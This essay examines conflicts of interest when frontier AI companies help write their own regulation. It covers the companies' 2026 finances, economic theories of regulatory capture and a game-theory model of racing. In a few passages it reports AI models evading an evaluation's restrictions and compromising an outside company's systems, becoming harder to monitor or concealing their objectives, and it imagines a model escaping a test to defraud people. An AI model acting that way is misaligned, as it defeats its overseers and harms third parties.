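# Conflicts of interest in industry-led AI governance

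## What a conflict of interest is, and where AI developers have one

In industry-led AI governance, the companies that build artificial intelligence write the rules for it, or help so much that the rules depend on them. These companies write the safety policies for their own models, advise legislatures on what the law should require and choose many of the outsiders who test their products. They also earn their money from those products. Critics call this a conflict of interest, while defenders answer that hardly anyone else knows enough about the technology to write rules that work.

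The companies discussed here are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes Claude. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, Meta owns Facebook, and xAI is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In September 2026, Altman and Amodei both called the most capable models dangerous and asked for regulation and for independent tests before release, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

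Rules for such companies can take several forms. Under self-regulation, an industry or a company writes and enforces its own rules. Under co-regulation, industry writes the rules or carries out the inspections, but a public authority can overrule and punish it. Under statutory regulation, a legislature sets the duties and a public body enforces them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, secure them and report serious incidents.

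### The definition and its neighbours

The usual definition comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) distinguishes a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, from a secondary interest, such as financial gain. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which professional judgment about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by the secondary one (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003).

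In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, slightly revised Thompson's definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. Thompson wrote of a tendency toward undue influence, while the committee required only circumstances that create a risk of it, and covered actions as well as judgments. The primary interest is whatever other people trust the professional to put first. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and most of them are legitimate within limits. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate, not because it corrupts more. The committee set no numerical threshold for "undue" influence, which remains a matter of judgment.

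A conflict therefore exists whether or not the secondary interest has swayed anyone. People accused of one often reply that money would never affect their decisions, but the committee thought this irrelevant because the finding describes their situation and implies nothing about their character. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, especially an institution's, and seriously trying to would intrude on many people's privacy. Sincerity is also weak protection, because people can be influenced without noticing. The US Office of Research Integrity's casebook for scientists similarly describes researchers who let other interests take precedence "knowingly or unknowingly".

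Some people make the better reply that others should ignore their interests and judge their decisions. The committee answered that most people affected by an expert's decision cannot assess it, and that those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. This seems to apply strongly to AI, since much of the evidence about a model's safety is held by the company that trained it.

Conflicts of interest are easy to confuse with bias, hypocrisy, corruption and regulatory capture. Bias is an actual distortion of judgment, and it has many causes besides interest; a researcher may favour a theory that earns her nothing. Hypocrisy is a gap between what people profess and what they do, whereas a company could follow its own advice fully and still have a conflict of interest in giving it. Corruption requires an act, typically the knowing exchange of a decision for a benefit. Regulatory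 capture is an outcome in government, where regulation is made or enforced in ways that serve the regulated industry's interests rather than the public's. Conflicted advice may contribute to capture, but a regulator can also discount such advice.

The committee also distinguished conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which both interests are primary. For example, a doctor may owe a contagious patient confidentiality and owe someone else protection from infection. Frontier developers sometimes describe their commercial success in a similar way, as something that serves safety. On the day of Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei said that its stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. The two interests overlap if revenue pays for safety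 research, but they conflict when delaying a release would be safer and releasing would make money. Amodei promised to take as long as necessary and to bend to neither business nor political pressure, so by his own account the commercial interest is secondary.

### The money at stake in December 2026

The size of that secondary interest is easiest to see at Anthropic, which has had to publish accounts. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. The figures come from the company's S-1, the registration document that US law requires before a first sale of shares to the public. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports from the amended S-1 of 2 November that third-quarter revenue was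 $16.96 billion, with an operating loss of $567 million, and that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That equals roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. A company with such obligations needs its sales to keep growing fast, and any rule that delays a release directly affects its ability to do that.

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after the largest offering on record, which raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share. At that price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only outstanding shares, and about $1.5 trillion including employees' options and restricted shares. Some headlines put its value at $2 trillion, based on the opening trade at $111.50, but the price was near $95 by mid-afternoon,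 according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Figures for OpenAI are less certain because it has not yet listed its shares and much of the press reporting relies on unnamed sources. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who put annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below an internal forecast. The chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave almost the same figure on the record for the end of September. Annualized revenue projects a recent pace over a full year, so it exceeds the money actually received. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of 1 December, based largely on unnamed sources, that OpenAI has told investors to expect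 revenue of $35 billion for all of 2026.

According to the same account, OpenAI filed for a listing in June, hoped to complete it in 2026 and now aims for the first half of 2027. It was still trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC and its unnamed sources, instead reported that OpenAI had completed a $15 billion round at the same valuation.

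The other developers' interests are partly tied to these two. Google owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, although Google's laboratory competes with Anthropic. SpaceX raised $75 billion, before extra shares for the underwriters, in its June offering at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion.

Anthropic's ownership structure weakens financial pressure from outside shareholders. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, so outside shareholders cannot outvote either. Financial pressure still comes from the company's computing bills and from the wealth that founders and employees hold in its stock. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust looks like a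 sound governance body rather than an AI safety body.

### A chief executive who believes his own warnings

A chief executive could sincerely believe his warnings about AI and also run a company that would gain if governments heeded them. Amodei comes close to this case. Nolan (2026) reports, in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, that he puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. On 12 September, less than ten weeks before his company went public, he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that urged the industry to slow development so that safety work could catch up.

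Two of the experts in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* accept that AI companies believe their safety arguments, but also see how the companies could gain from them. Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European branch, called many of the companies' safety views "very genuinely held". He also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic have little protection against cheaper open-weight models, which customers can run and modify on their own machines. Mozilla had estimated in September that such models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. Kristy Loke of King's College London, who studies Chinese AI governance, found the timing "very suspicious", since Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American prices just as American companies asked for a slowdown. She attributed the request to both safety concerns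 and commercial anxiety.

The warnings can also hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". In February, President Trump had already directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because it refused to allow some military and surveillance uses. The company also told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, so it was making this appeal before the share offering approached.

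The financial interest can also favour reassurance. A company selling shares has reason to sound like a safe investment, and Mowshowitz, who is himself greatly worried about AI, thinks Anthropic's S-1 plays down the danger. Nolan was struck that a company would warn investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both may be right, since the warning is extraordinary for a prospectus but may still be mild compared with what some people at Anthropic believe.

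This executive has a conflict of interest under the Institute of Medicine's definition. Legislators and the public rely on him for an honest estimate of the danger, his company's fortunes depend on how they respond, and the risk of distortion remains even if he is honest and some of the pressures offset one another. The conflict is a reason to seek confirmation from people without a stake, not to conclude that the warning is false. Confirmation is probably most needed for his proposed remedy, because outsiders can gather evidence on whether AI is dangerous, while the choice between one rule and another can move a great deal of money between companies. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will on its own admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A sincere person could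 defend that policy by arguing that a company that pauses alone merely hands the lead to someone less careful, but the policy is also cheaper for Anthropic than pausing alone.

### Who relies on a developer's judgment

Frontier developers meet the definition in several roles, and the people who depend on them differ from one role to the next.

Lawmakers rely on AI developers for expert advice. *AI titans influencing regulation* (Chalfant, 2026) collects opposing views of this role. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that governments are so short of expertise that they "often don't know what questions to ask", and that rules written without industry's knowledge could fail or do harm. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group affiliated with a pro-AI political fund, warned that shutting industry out would produce ignorant policy. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving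 Door Project, a watchdog group, wanted AI companies to be the subjects of regulation "rather than its author", but he too thought that government should collect as much information from them as it can. All three therefore agree that government needs industry's knowledge. That need makes the conflict of interest more serious, because a lawmaker who depends on an adviser for the facts will find it hard to notice when the adviser has slanted them.

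Hauser's objection applies more to the developer's role in writing standards. In April 2026 Altman published a blueprint for federal AI regulation, which he called "people-first policy ideas". When a company's draft becomes a standard, legislators rely on the company to have set the right requirements. So do smaller developers, who must comply with the standard, and customers, who are likely to see compliance as a sign of safety.

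A developer also judges whether its own models are safe enough to release. Customers rely on that judgment, and so does anyone a model might harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's models evaded the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reported that misaligned outcomes on an internal computer-use test had fallen to 3.4%, from 18.8% for an earlier model. It also disclosed an unfavourable finding, that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. Still, OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what the result meant for the release. Anthropic has told investors that its ability to measure its models' alignment, or how far they behave as intended, may decline as the models get better at concealing their objectives.

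Outside evaluation is the natural remedy, but a developer that funds or hosts the evaluators brings its own interest into the evaluation. Readers rely on the developer to have picked competent evaluators and shown them what matters, and evaluators who hope for further work or access have a secondary interest too. The US government's own evaluation body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates some companies' models, though it began by taking voluntary submissions.

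The definition does not fit political donors well. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all started spending on politics, but voters rely on politicians, not donors, for disinterested judgment, so the conflict of interest belongs to the politician who takes the money.

Open lobbying is generally not a conflict of interest in itself. The concept grew out of the law on fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must act for someone else. A lobbyist owes the public no such duty, and nobody expects one to be impartial. But frontier developers often lobby and advise through the same people, sometimes in the same meeting. A senator can routinely discount a company's request for a particular clause. It is much harder to know how far to discount the same company's estimate of when its models will become dangerous, and the senator may have few other people to ask.

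## Why a company might ask to be regulated

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published a proposal for binding law on frontier models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind made related appeals within hours. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, point out that most businesses have fought limits on competition, and they take the appeals as a sign that the developers trust neither themselves nor each other. But since the 1970s, economists have described several ways in which a company can profit from the regulation of its own industry. A company may also ask for rules because it fears harm that it cannot prevent alone. These motives often occur together, but they lead to somewhat different requests, so the details of a request are some evidence of the motive behind it.

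### Protection from competitors

George Stigler gave the classic account in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), concluding that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). A government can keep out newcomers, suppress substitutes and hold up prices, which companies cannot do for themselves. A few companies with a great deal at stake will organise to get these favours, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not organise to stop them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece, uses the standard example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline in the United States. Regulators can also favour an industry without writing a new rule. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the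 agency overseeing American offshore drilling, which, before the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, had accepted meals and gifts from the companies it regulated.

An AI company that wanted Stigler's kind of protection would ask for licences that limit entry or for restrictions on substitutes. Amodei's proposal includes something close to a restriction on substitutes. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and tighten measures against distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. He argues that a secure American lead would give companies room to develop their models more carefully. But because Chinese open-weight models compete on price, these are probably also the parts of his proposal that would help Anthropic most directly.

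Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a narrower mechanism in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983). A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs enough. The competitors then produce less or charge more, which lets the company sell more or raise its own price. It profits if the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost. A company with this motive would favour requirements with a high fixed cost and would resist exemptions for small competitors.

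David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and previously advised the White House on AI, sees this mechanism in Amodei's plan. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb." He added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

### What a fixed cost does to large and small developers

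Suppose a safety law makes every AI developer, whatever its size, spend $20 million a year on audits, reports and security. That is 0.04% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, but 20% for one with revenue of $100 million, which few companies could survive. If the small developer closes, half of its customers might move to the large one, bringing $50 million in new revenue. If the large developer keeps half of that after the cost of serving them, it gains $25 million, which is more than the $20 million it spends on compliance.

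Now suppose the law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, the threshold for the heavier duties in California's 2025 law on frontier models.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |
| $499 million | 4% | 0% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

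With the exemption, the small developer pays nothing and stays in business. The large one still pays $20 million but gains no customers, so the law gives it no advantage over small competitors. A company that supports the exemption is therefore hard to accuse of using compliance costs to drive startups out of business.

The objection still applies to developers just above the revenue threshold. A developer with revenue of $500 million spends a hundred times as large a share of it on compliance as the biggest developer does. The threshold can also discourage growth. At a profit margin of 10%, a developer with revenue of $499 million earns $49.9 million. Above the threshold, after paying $20 million for compliance, it would need revenue of $699 million to earn as much, so growing to any size in between would reduce its profit. A legislature could phase the duties in, requiring simple reports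 at first and full audits only at several billion dollars in revenue, but it would then check mid-sized developers less closely, and some of them may have dangerous models.

Many proposals set the threshold by computing power instead, because revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. They count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps in training. In October 2026, Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs as a frontier model. He said on 30 November that leading models use about 10²⁷, roughly a hundred times that threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That is plausible for any fixed threshold, since computing power gets cheaper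 and developers far behind the leaders will in time cross it. But Sacks also wrote that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces. On that view, the remedy is a higher threshold, one that rises over time, or a revenue test alongside the computing test.

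Exemptions for small companies do less to protect open-weight models. Townhall names Meta as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process, because its models are open. But the same article puts Meta's profit last year above $60 billion, so a $20 million audit would be a minor expense. A law would hurt Meta's open models mainly if it required something a developer can't do after releasing the weights, such as monitoring for misuse or withdrawing a dangerous model. A closed developer can meet such a requirement by spending money, but an open one might have to stop releasing its weights. Meta is too large for an exemption based on revenue to prevent that.

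The duty could still be justified. People can remove a downloaded model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and models altered this way are already being distributed. Catherine Flick of the University of Staffordshire told Tom's Hardware that the potential harm outweighs the benefit to security researchers. Businesses that adapt an open model for their own use have a more modest complaint. They need to know whether the law would treat them as developers, and a badly drafted bill could give them duties that only the original developer can perform.

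Companies also have commercial reasons to support open release, and a lenient rule for open models can serve their interests as much as a strict one. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) recounts that Google asked the European Union in 2021 to leave open-source software outside the AI Act, and that the final Act exempts many open-source systems. There is no settled definition of "open source" for AI models, so companies gain by promoting one that covers their own. Meta called its Llama models open source, although others disputed the label.

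### Weak rules that forestall strict ones

A company that expects to be regulated anyway may prefer to get a mild version early. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in "Self-Regulation and Social Welfare" (2000), a paper about corporate environmental policy. They assumed that citizens must spend time and money campaigning for a law. Suppose that a strict law is worth 10 to the campaigners and that the campaign costs them 5. If the industry does nothing, they gain 5 by campaigning, so they campaign. If the industry voluntarily adopts measures worth 6 to them, the strict law would add only 4, which is less than the campaign costs, so they don't campaign.

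The campaigners are better off in this example, because they get measures worth 6 instead of a net gain of 5. Maxwell and his colleagues likewise found conditions under which self-regulation benefits both sides once the cost of influencing policy is counted. They also found that American companies cut their toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, which fits the idea that the threat of a law prompts voluntary action.

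The happy result depends on the campaigners knowing what the voluntary measures are worth. If they value the measures at 6 and the true value is 2, they were wrong to stay at home. Yew and Judge are most useful on this point. They use the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technologies that help a company avoid existing law and activities, chiefly lobbying, that change future law. In their view, AI safety techniques can also change future law. When a company publishes its own evaluations and promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability, it starts to look like the technical authority on the subject, and lawmakers may see less need for mandatory rules. Appealing to the immaturity of the science can have the same effect. In 2024, when California was considering a safety bill, Amodei called that immaturity a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".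 Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone. A good evaluation can make a model safer and also delay a law, so its effect on legislation needs separate study.

Weak laws, like voluntary measures, can forestall stricter rules. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) cites Washington state's law on facial recognition. Many advocates wanted to ban police use of the technology, but the law that passed, with Microsoft's support, relied on optional audits and consultation. The paper warns of a similar outcome for AI, in which a federal law requires some basic disclosures and stops the states from requiring more.

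A weak rule may even leave people less safe than no rule, depending on whom it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models both the company that creates a general-purpose AI system and the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. It finds that a low safety standard that binds only the specialists can make the final product less safe in the model, presumably because the creator can leave more of the safety work to them. This result is relevant to the common proposal to regulate the uses of AI but not the underlying technology. If a developer made that proposal and resisted any duty on itself, wanting a weak rule would be a likely explanation. One would also expect such a company to offer commitments when strict bills are close to passing and to lose interest in those commitments when the bills fail.

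### One federal rule, and protection from lawsuits

A company that operates in every state benefits financially from a single national rule. Such a rule replaces many sets of reports and definitions with one, and it removes the risk that one large state will impose much stricter duties than the rest. Supporters of preemption also say that differing state rules would slow innovation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Opponents worry that Congress moves slowly and that a weak federal law would block stronger state laws.

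A company trying to avoid state AI laws has a reason to support a federal safety law that it does not particularly want. In July 2025, the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI laws. LawAI, a research group, concluded that a new attempt would probably have to include some substantive federal policy, since its Republican backers would need the votes of about seven Democratic senators. A company could accept some federal duties in exchange for a clause preempting state laws. It would insist on that clause, and would become less enthusiastic about the bill if Congress removed it.

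Just Security notes that the state laws the White House most wants to override include some that require frontier developers to report on safety and some that could hold them liable for catastrophic harm. A federal law that overrides these could therefore shield developers from lawsuits without mentioning lawsuits prominently, or it could do so openly by making compliance with its safety rules a defence in court. This may matter more to a large company than audit costs because, as Townhall puts it, audits cost roughly the same for everyone, while liability grows with what a product does.

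There is a respectable case for some protection from liability. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, compares AI with railroads, telecommunications, electricity and the internet. American law sharply limited providers' liability when customers misused these technologies, and Ball thinks no AI developer could bear the risk of everything its customers do. He would keep developers liable for their own conduct, for example if a model escaped during an internal test and began to defraud people.

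People disagree about whether courts can do the regulator's job. Dickinson would rely mostly on existing tort, contract and criminal law, because he expects rules written for one technology to become outdated and to entrench the leading companies. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues, in effect, that damages and insurance work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that Anthropic describes to its investors, so the article calls for licensing and independent testing before deployment. Neither argument supports a company that wants regulation in exchange for immunity, and asking for that exchange would be good evidence of the company's motive.

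### Trust and fear of harm

Customers cannot easily check whether a model is safe, and a credible public rule can reassure them. Such a rule may also protect careful companies from others' mistakes, since an accident at one laboratory could turn the public against the whole industry. A company that wanted to be trusted would favour tests whose results the public can see and want its competitors to pass them too.

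A company's desire for trust can also give it a reason to oppose a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies, he says, then usually take more interest in the practice. If good practice wins employees and customers, a law that requires it of everyone takes away some of Anthropic's advantage. Sacks gives a less flattering account of the same incentive. In a post of 13 September 2026, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably, so making models more reliable is "simply good business".

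A company that is really concerned about harm may ask for a law because its own caution cannot protect the public if a competitor goes ahead anyway. Amodei therefore wants every company bound: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* gives this some theoretical support. In its model, when adequate standards bind both the creator of a general-purpose system and the specialists who adapt it, each can count on the other's effort, and safety and performance can both end up higher than without regulation. A company can then gain from a law without taking anything from its rivals.

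A concerned company should be willing to accept duties that fall hardest on itself and to make some commercial sacrifices before the law requires them. Anthropic has made some: it postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and it plans to test a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model in research on later ones. InfoCom points out that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. A concerned company might well choose a short wait for itself, since a long one would put it behind its competitors, but so might a company that mainly wanted to look responsible. The gap between the two waits is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

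### Bootleggers and Baptists

In "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of how people with moral and financial motives can support the same regulation. In parts of the American South, Baptists supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drinking on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the laws because the stores were their competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping them.

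Whether Sunday closing was a good law depended on what it did to drinking, public order and personal freedom. The bootleggers' profits count against the law, but do not by themselves make it a bad one. Their support is a reason to look closely at the details.

The details of a regulation can matter a great deal. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that, in practice, new coal-fired power plants had to install scrubbers to remove sulphur, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups supported the requirement because they wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states supported it because it stopped their customers from switching to cleaner western coal. A simple limit on emissions would have let each plant find the cheapest way to comply. The aim was sound, but the coal producers had helped to get a version that cost more than necessary.

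The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies Yandle's idea to AI. Safety advocates are the Baptists, and the danger is that industry will steer the rules they inspire. The analogy fits frontier companies slightly less neatly, since the Baptist and the bootlegger may be the same person there, but its practical lesson still applies. One can ask of any rule a developer proposes whether it would be worth having if the developer gained nothing, and whether another design would make people as safe while giving the developer less of an advantage. An audit requirement with a sensible threshold might pass both tests, while a vague duty that only closed models can meet would need much stronger justification.

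### The capture charge, step by step

Sacks has made the charge of regulatory capture for longer than most. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan Freedom Bunker article sympathetic to him, quotes the phrase. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute makes a milder version of the charge, but he and Sacks agree on less than one might expect.

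The charge holds only if the companies would gain from protection. Von Thun argues that they would, because they are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Sacks describes companies in a much stronger position. In September he told Amodei and Altman that they had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and reminded them that they claimed to be pulling further ahead. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because a company whose lead is widening by itself has little need for a legal barrier, though it might want one as insurance. Von Thun's account gives the companies the stronger motive, and it is also the one that fits the price competition from open-weight models.

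The next claim is that the proposed rules would burden rivals more. The worked example supports this for a fixed cost without an exemption, but largely refutes it for small firms when the law includes one. Townhall seems to misread how thresholds work when it warns that, under an approval process based on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". A startup below such a threshold would ordinarily not need approval. The warning makes more sense for a startup trying to reach the frontier, because it would need approval just when its spending on training was highest.

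Regulation can impose delays as well as costs. In August 2026 Sacks called the proposed federal oversight a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already employ the lawyers and security teams needed to get through certification, while startups and open-source developers would struggle more. But if only frontier models need certification, the process would delay Anthropic and OpenAI while smaller competitors catch up, which would be a strange thing for them to want for purely commercial reasons.

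Sacks also argues that if the companies' unreleased models are frightening, they can slow down now without a law, and that making their preferred regulation a condition for slowing down "will look like blackmail". The reply is that two companies cannot restrain Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese laboratories, and that a voluntary promise fails if one company abandons it. Still, Sacks is right that the companies could do more alone than they have. Their failure to do so weakens their claim to sincerity more than it weakens the case for a law, because a law would bind them whether or not they were sincere.

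Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process "that supersedes product liability", and Townhall complained that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability. Amodei addressed it in his November essay, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with on his blog, thezvi. Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further "in most areas", and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. On their face, these positions give up the two things that a company seeking weak federal law would value most, which are freedom from stricter state laws and protection from lawsuits.

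The words "primarily" and "most" leave room for some preemption. Amodei also wants companies to pay for harm only when they fail to take reasonable care, which is less demanding than strict liability, where a company pays even if it was careful. American courts often accept compliance with a safety law as some evidence of care, so a law could help a defendant even without a formal shield. But a company that mainly wanted immunity would be unlikely to volunteer that compliance should not provide it. At least until a bill tests it, this position makes the liability part of the charge much weaker against Anthropic, but not against OpenAI or Google.

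A company's support for a law does not by itself make the law regulatory capture. In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) defines capture as the use of economic or political power to turn regulation into unjust enrichment. He argues that AI safety has enormous potential for it and examines the harms that captured rules could do. Under his definition, a critic must prove both that a developer's gain is unjust and that the developer's power shaped the rule to produce it. A rule that makes dangerous models safer and costs a small developer nothing would not be capture merely because Anthropic supported it.

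Regulatory capture may also produce weak rules or none. This was the main fear of the 17 experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) likewise treat interference by industry, with governments as accomplices, as a problem in AI policy generally. If these researchers are right, defeating a law because AI companies favour it could still benefit the industry. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in startups have an interest in light regulation, just as large laboratories may have an interest in heavy regulation. These interests do not refute Sacks's argument about compute thresholds or Amodei's argument for audits.

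Von Thun draws a more limited conclusion than Sacks does. He fears a "safety cartel" and does not want the companies to decide which risks are acceptable or who may compete. As an alternative, he pointed Tom's Hardware to the EU's AI Act, which sets duties that the leading developers did not shape alone. He would add competition rules, and interoperability requirements that make it easier for customers to switch AI companies. Whether a developer supports those requirements is a useful test of its motives, because they would not protect its market position.

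## Why a company that wants rules keeps racing until they come

David Sacks argued that companies that fear their own models could slow down now, without waiting for a law. Some of their leaders say they would rather slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why coordination should be so hard. A two-player game partly explains the difficulty.

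### A game between two companies

Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to race or slow down, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented and represent everything a company cares about, including its profits and safety.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

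If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither company could gain by changing its own choice alone. Yet both would prefer that both slow, which would give them 3 each, so each could sincerely campaign for a law that slows them both and keep racing until it passes.

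A legal penalty for racing makes companies slow down only if it exceeds what they gain by racing, which is 1 whether or not the other company races. With a penalty of 0.5, a lone racer gets 3.5, more than the 3 it would get if both slowed down, and a company racing against another racer gets 0.5, more than the nothing it would get by slowing down alone. Both keep racing, and each is 0.5 worse off. With a penalty of 2, a lone racer gets only 2, so both companies slow down. If the regulator catches only one racer in four, the penalty has to exceed 4. A fine of a few million dollars would probably not change the behavior of a company of Anthropic's size.

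A company that has committed to large future payments may lose even more by slowing alone. Suppose slowing alone yields −1 instead of 0, and the penalty for racing is 1.5. If a company expects its rival to slow, it will slow too, because slowing yields 3 and racing yields 2.5. If it expects its rival to race, it will race, because racing yields −0.5 and slowing yields −1. Both companies slowing and both racing are now equilibria, and only a penalty above 2 rules out the race. A company that has staked more on fast growth therefore needs a stricter rule to make it slow.

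### When the rule freezes the ranking

A rule could also preserve the companies' ranking at the time it takes effect. Suppose A is ahead, and keeping its lead raises A's payoff by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5. Under the rule, A gets 3.5 and B gets 2.5. Both still prefer this to racing, but A now has two reasons to want the rule, since it makes development safer and protects A's position.

If the danger is instead imaginary, slowing down makes nobody safer. Apart from the ranking, slowing down is then worth no more to the companies than racing.

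| | Both race | The rule slows both, and the danger is real | The rule slows both, and the danger is imaginary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the leader | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| B, the follower | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A supports the rule in both cases, so an outsider who sees only that support cannot tell whether A fears a disaster or wants to keep its lead. A's own executives may not be sure either. B's support is better evidence, because B gains from the rule only if the danger is real.

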